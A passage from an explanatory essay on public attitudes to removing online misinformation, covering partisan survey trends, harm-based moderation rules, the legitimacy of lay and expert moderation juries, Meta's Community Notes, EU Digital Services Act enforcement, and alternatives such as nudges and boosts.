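| Tech companies: Republicans | not given | at most 39% | 48% | 47% |

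The party gap over government restrictions grew from almost nothing in 2018 to at least 35 points in 2021, then fell to 15 by 2025. The gap over tech companies also narrowed, from at least 37 points to 26. Kozyreva's respondents made their choices in late 2021, when the parties were unusually far apart.

Most of the recent narrowing of the partisan gap came from Democrats, who supported government restrictions most when Biden was president and least when Trump was. Distrust of Trump's government can't be the only reason, because Democrats' support for restrictions by tech companies also fell, by 8 points. Among all adults, support for having tech companies restrict extremely violent content fell even more, from 71% to 58%, so the change wasn't limited to misinformation. Republicans' support for government restrictions rose by only 4 points once their party was back in power. That fits a fairly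 stable objection to restricting speech, although their support had dropped after Biden took office.

Support levels in Pew's surveys are not comparable with the experiment's removal rates. Pew asked about "steps", which could include labels, mentioned the loss of freedom, and described no particular post or harm. In the summer of 2021 at most 39% of Republicans wanted tech companies to take such steps, yet a few months later Republicans in the experiment chose to remove about half of the posts. Other wording can raise support further. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022) cites a poll in which 67.2% of strong Republicans thought platforms should try to reduce the spread of misinformation.

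ABC News' *Americans value press freedom, but new surveys show support for restrictions in certain cases* (2026) reports Pew figures showing that 53% of adults thought it more important to prevent inaccurate reporting, even if this limits press freedom, while 45% put press freedom first. Two years earlier, the split on a similar question was 51% to 46% (Reason, 2024). These questions are about journalists, and someone who would restrict a newspaper might not remove an ordinary user's post.

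St. Aubin (2026) reports in *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power in Politics* that 69% of adults said in June 2026 that social media companies have too much power and influence in politics. In 2024, 84% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats said so, according to MediaPost's *Pew Finds Republicans And Democrats Agree On Something*. This agreement does not extend to moderation, because one person may resent the companies for deleting too much and another for letting falsehoods spread.

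## What the findings mean for governing platforms

Kozyreva and colleagues wanted their results to help platforms and lawmakers write rules. They argue that platforms cannot assume users will endorse their policies, and that ignoring people's preferences risks losing public trust. They draw partly on network communitarianism, a theory of internet regulation which holds that an online community's rules are legitimate only if the community supports them. Policymakers should therefore find out what people would decide in a moderator's place. Surveys like this one also make it harder for politicians and chief executives to get away with self-serving claims about what the public wants.

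### The case for harm-based rules

The paper's discussion contains the outline of a policy:

- Platforms should develop a common policy openly and apply it consistently.
- They should weigh how much harm a falsehood can do and whether the account has spread falsehoods before.
- They should not treat people differently because of who they are or which party they support.
- They should demand stronger proof before suspending an account than before deleting a post.
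- They should try labels, warnings and prompts that slow sharing before they remove anything.

The experiment directly supports weighing harm and repetition. It also supports caution about suspensions, since respondents were less willing to suspend accounts than to delete posts. The experiment did not test the advice to try labels first, which is based instead on the legal principle of proportionality, under which authorities should use harsh measures only when strictly necessary.

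Kozyreva and colleagues see the large differences between topics as a hurdle, because policymakers would have to work out how harmful each kind of misinformation is. The public's ranking would be a poor substitute, since respondents were most lenient toward climate change denial and may have underrated a harm that builds up slowly and has few identifiable victims.

The authors do not think a survey can settle these trade-offs, writing that people's preferences are "not the only benchmark" for them. Lewandowsky was blunter in the press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, saying that free-speech absolutists such as Elon Musk were "out of touch with public opinion." By then, Musk had dropped Twitter's policy on COVID-19 misinformation and reinstated suspended accounts.

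He is right about strict absolutism, since even respondents who put free expression first mostly chose to remove Holocaust denial. But many people want much less moderation without being absolutists, and Musk could be right even if he is out of touch with the public.

### Objections to following the public

One purpose of a right to free speech is to protect people whose views the majority would like to silence, so a majority can't decide how far the right extends. The party gap gives this objection some practical relevance. A platform that deleted every kind of post that most respondents chose to remove would have gone against Republicans' choices in about half of their cases.

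The authors concede part of this point in their caveat. Another reply is that every platform needs some rule, and leaving everything up is also a decision, which a few executives usually make. Public opinion can help in choosing among policies that all respect the right to free speech, even if it can't define that right. In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private companies. That answers the legal objection better than the moral one, because a few companies control so much public discussion that their rules can silence people almost as effectively as a law.

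Calvert (2025), in *Pew Survey Shows Growing Skepticism Toward Federal Censorship of Online Speech*, makes the legal case against policing falsehoods. He was writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. In *United States v. Alvarez*, a case about lying about having won the Medal of Honor, the Supreme Court concluded that speech does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false. It loses protection when it causes a legally recognized harm, such as fraud or damage to someone's reputation, and otherwise the preferred remedy is counterspeech, which means answering a falsehood with more information.

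American law also weighs harm, but it requires a much closer link between the words and the damage than the fact that a riot followed certain posts. The two sides are closer on mild measures, because the paper advises starting with fact-checking labels, and these are a form of counterspeech, which Calvert's tradition favors.

Calvert also argues that support for policing falsehoods is slipping, citing the fall in Pew's figures between 2023 and 2025. He thinks this puts "light tailwinds" behind more permissive policies. But majorities still wanted both the government and technology companies to restrict false information, which Calvert calls highly problematic. His case rests on the danger of letting officials decide what is false, so it would be just as strong if support were rising. The decline is a bigger problem for anyone who wants rules to follow opinion, because much of it came from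 Democrats after a Republican became president. If a platform adjusted its rules to each new poll, its moderation would depend on who held office.

Harm is also hard to predict, and a real moderator has to act before anyone knows what a post will lead to. Suppose one antivaccination post in a thousand puts somebody in hospital. A platform that deletes all thousand prevents that one case but also deletes 999 posts that would have hurt nobody. If it waits for the harm to appear, the harmful post will already have reached its audience.

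Mild measures look better under this kind of uncertainty. Labeling the 999 harmless posts harms their authors far less than deleting them, so a platform can justify a label even when the risk that a post will cause harm is much lower. A platform can also check whether an account has repeatedly shared misinformation, which is much easier than predicting whether a post will lead to a riot. A small minority of users share most of the false content online, so penalties for repeat offenders would not affect most people.

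Even when the consequences are known, people may disagree about what counts as harm. In *What we learned about free speech in 2025*, Zilinsky (2025) describes experiments by the psychologist Emily Kubin and co-authors. In one, each participant read 10 of 25 scenarios, such as someone telling a child with a peanut allergy that cookies contain no peanuts. Participants rated how false and harmful each statement was and said whether they would censor the speaker. They favored censorship when they thought a statement was both false and harmful, although Americans in another of the studies had said censorship was generally unacceptable.

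A third study by Kubin's team found that people are more likely to see their political opponents' ideas as harmful. This complicates harm-based rules, because moderators on a real platform have to judge harm for themselves, and their politics can influence that judgment. The choice of moderators therefore matters a great deal.

### Who should decide

People can agree that a platform should remove a post and still deny that the platform's owner is entitled to make that decision. Participants in the 2023 experiment said only what should happen to posts and accounts, so the results measure their preferences but not the legitimacy of whoever decides. A decision-maker has legitimacy when the public accepts that it is entitled to decide, including people who dislike the decision.

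Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, measured legitimacy directly by asking 3,000 Americans in July and August 2023 to rate "juries," panels that would decide whether online content should be labeled "harmfully misleading." Each respondent saw 20 juries in pairs. The researchers varied who sat on each jury, how many members it had, whether the members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and whether they discussed the content with each other.

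Respondents had to suppose that the jury had made a decision they disagreed with. Almost anyone will accept a referee who rules in their favor, so acceptance after an unwelcome ruling is the better test. They then answered five questions about matters such as the jury's fairness and trustworthiness, on a seven-point scale. The average ratings, calculated from the published estimates, were as follows:

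| Who decides | Legitimacy (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| Three domain experts, with discussion | 4.3 |
| Three domain experts, without discussion | 4.2 |
| 30 nationally representative laypeople, tested, with discussion | 4.2 |
| 30 politically balanced laypeople, tested, with discussion | 4.2 |
| Three professional fact-checkers, without discussion | 4.1 |
| Three journalists, without discussion | 3.7 |
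| Three politically balanced laypeople, untested, without discussion | 3.6 |
| Three nationally representative laypeople, untested, without discussion | 3.4 |
| Three users of the platform, untested, without discussion | 3.2 |
| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| The head of the company | 2.8 |
| A coin flip | 2.8 |

Respondents considered a decision by the head of a social media company about as legitimate as a coin flip. This is a problem for platforms, because their biggest moderation decisions have usually been made that way. The results for laypeople are more encouraging. The best lay juries were rated as legitimate as experts who worked without discussion, and when respondents had to choose between two juries, they picked the best lay juries about as often as experts who did discuss. Increasing a jury from three people to 30 raised its legitimacy, but increasing it from 30 to 3,000 did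 not, so a platform could run such a jury fairly cheaply.

Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, but still above basic lay juries. They rated the best lay juries above the best expert panels, while Democrats preferred the experts and independents rated the two about equally. Republicans also rated lay juries higher when the jurors had passed the knowledge test, so they apparently don't object to expertise itself. Martel and colleagues suggest that they distrust experts, perhaps because they suspect them of political bias. A well-designed lay jury might therefore be the best compromise between the parties.

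These juries decided only whether to apply a label, and people might demand more from a panel that could delete posts. Respondents also never saw an actual decision, and someone who tolerates an unwelcome hypothetical ruling may feel differently about a real one on their own post.

Respondents gave algorithms a low rating, but platforms can't review millions of posts without them, and the 2023 paper's preprint describes its results as a guide for both human and algorithmic moderators. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) compared 1,854 people with six AI reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Both the people and the models had to pick which of two invented posts was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer and the models' reasoning was 51% to 306% longer.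 An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that people and AI models also used the features of posts in similar ways. Davidson suggests that platforms could use long reasoning to pick out hard cases for human review. But while people's response times and the length of the models' reasoning were closely correlated when averaged by type of language (0.85 to 0.93), they were only weakly correlated for single decisions (0.15 to 0.19), so reasoning length may not be much use for sorting individual posts.

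### What companies and governments have done

In January 2025 Meta announced it would end its partnerships with professional fact-checkers in the United States, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained of "too much censorship." Facebook and Instagram had mainly used the fact-checkers' verdicts to label posts and show them to fewer people. Meta was therefore giving up the kind of mild measure that Kozyreva and colleagues wanted platforms to try first.

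Its replacement, Community Notes, is also a labeling system. Volunteers write notes that add context to a post, and Meta publishes a note only if contributors with different political views agree that it is helpful. Martel and colleagues doubt that even Meta's right-leaning users wanted the change, since Republicans in their survey trusted fact-checkers more than basic lay juries. They did not test Community Notes, though, and its requirement that contributors with different views agree makes it somewhat similar to the politically balanced juries that did well.

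The weakness of Community Notes so far is low coverage. After a year and a half in the United States, Meta reported more than 1.4 million contributors but only a little over 50,000 published notes, or about 0.036 notes per contributor, according to Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*. Meta also said that more than 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026, but that figure does not measure how many misleading posts went without one. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. That share is very low, although a single website is a small sample.

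In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step toward ending professional fact-checking there. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the company gave no timeline. Loupia's *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (2026) reports that fact-checkers keep working during the test and the public cannot see the notes. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, urged Meta to keep both systems, partly because the notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

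The US government changed course in the same month as Meta. On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship." He accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to suppress speech under the guise of fighting misinformation, and pledged that federal employees would not unconstitutionally restrict Americans' speech. The 2023 findings don't really contradict the order. Respondents acted as a platform's moderators, and someone can want Facebook to delete a post without wanting officials to pressure Facebook. Pew's respondents, too, have consistently been more willing to let companies restrict false information than to let the government do it.

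The administration has since taken its campaign to Europe. In May 2025 the State Department threatened to deny visas to foreign officials who "censor" Americans online. The campaign's main target is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, which has applied since 2024. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, counts the spread of disinformation among these risks in its announcement *Fractured reality* (2026).

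In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for breaching the DSA's transparency rules. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the United States will join Musk's attempt to overturn it. In July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposals for fixing the breaches, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).

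Much of the DSA's recent enforcement has had little to do with the dilemma in the experiment. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reviews cases including a fine for the shopping platform Temu over a weak risk assessment, and preliminary findings about children's safety and addictive features such as infinite scroll. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can now respond, and if the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

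The scam advertisements are harmful misinformation in the ordinary sense, but hardly anyone defends a fraudster's right to advertise. In these cases the Commission is checking whether a company studied its risks and acted on them. It can do this without deciding whether a lawful post is true. This avoids some of the danger of officials policing opinion, but the hard choices about lawful falsehoods mostly stay with the platforms.

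### From removing posts to changing platforms

Several of the experiment's authors have since worked on ways to reduce the harm of misinformation without deleting it. In 2024 Kozyreva, Hertwig and an international team published a toolbox of measures aimed at individual users, based on more than 80 studies. It has three categories:

- Nudges change behavior at the moment of decision. A platform might ask users to think about accuracy, or add a short delay before they can share a post.
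- Boosts build skills that people can use anywhere. One is lateral reading, which means leaving a web page to check what other sources say about it. Another is inoculation, which teaches people to recognize manipulation tactics before they meet them.
- Refutation corrects false beliefs, for example through debunking and fact-checking.

Boosts are the most interesting of these for the free-speech dilemma because they leave every post online and require no authority to rule on what is true. They also work, at least in experiments. In April 2026 the Joint Research Centre published *Fractured Reality*, by Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and ten colleagues, including Kozyreva, Hertwig and Lorenz-Spreen. The report describes a large study that tested nine measures side by side. Almost all of them made people better at judging accuracy and choosing what to share, and media literacy tips did particularly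 well.

The effects are modest, however, and people have to make the effort. In a 2025 survey of 97,000 internet users worldwide, only 25% said they would use a fact-checking website to check something they suspected was false. A boost also does little for third parties. Learning to read laterally may protect me from a false claim about vaccines, but not a baby whose parents believed it.

Scharfbillig and colleagues still support platforms acting against misinformation, including by suspending repeat offenders, and they cite surveys showing that the public largely approves. They also report some evidence for measures short of deletion. In an experiment in ten countries, moving unreliable websites down a search engine's results cut engagement with misinformation by more than half. But they think the platforms' business model probably outweighs all of these measures. Most platforms sell advertising,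 so they earn more when people stay longer, and their algorithms favor whatever holds attention. Negative and divisive material often holds attention well, whether or not it is true.

If this is right, a moderator who deletes false posts is working against a system that keeps rewarding people for writing them. Scharfbillig and colleagues therefore propose taxing digital advertising, to push companies toward other ways of making money. They also want users to be able to choose their recommendation algorithms, including ones from other companies.

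Users can't easily solve the problem by leaving. Studies have found that people would want to be paid to give up social media alone, but would pay to have it switched off for both themselves and their friends. Many apparently stay because others do, which is a good reason to change the rules for whole platforms.

Letting people choose their algorithm partly answers the objection about majorities, because people who disagree about moderation would no longer have to share one feed. It fits less well with the rest of *Fractured Reality*, which raises the concern that personalized feeds leave people without a common picture of the world. Someone who enjoys election conspiracy theories could pick an algorithm that supplies more of them. If a crowd of such people then storms a parliament, they harm others who never chose that feed.
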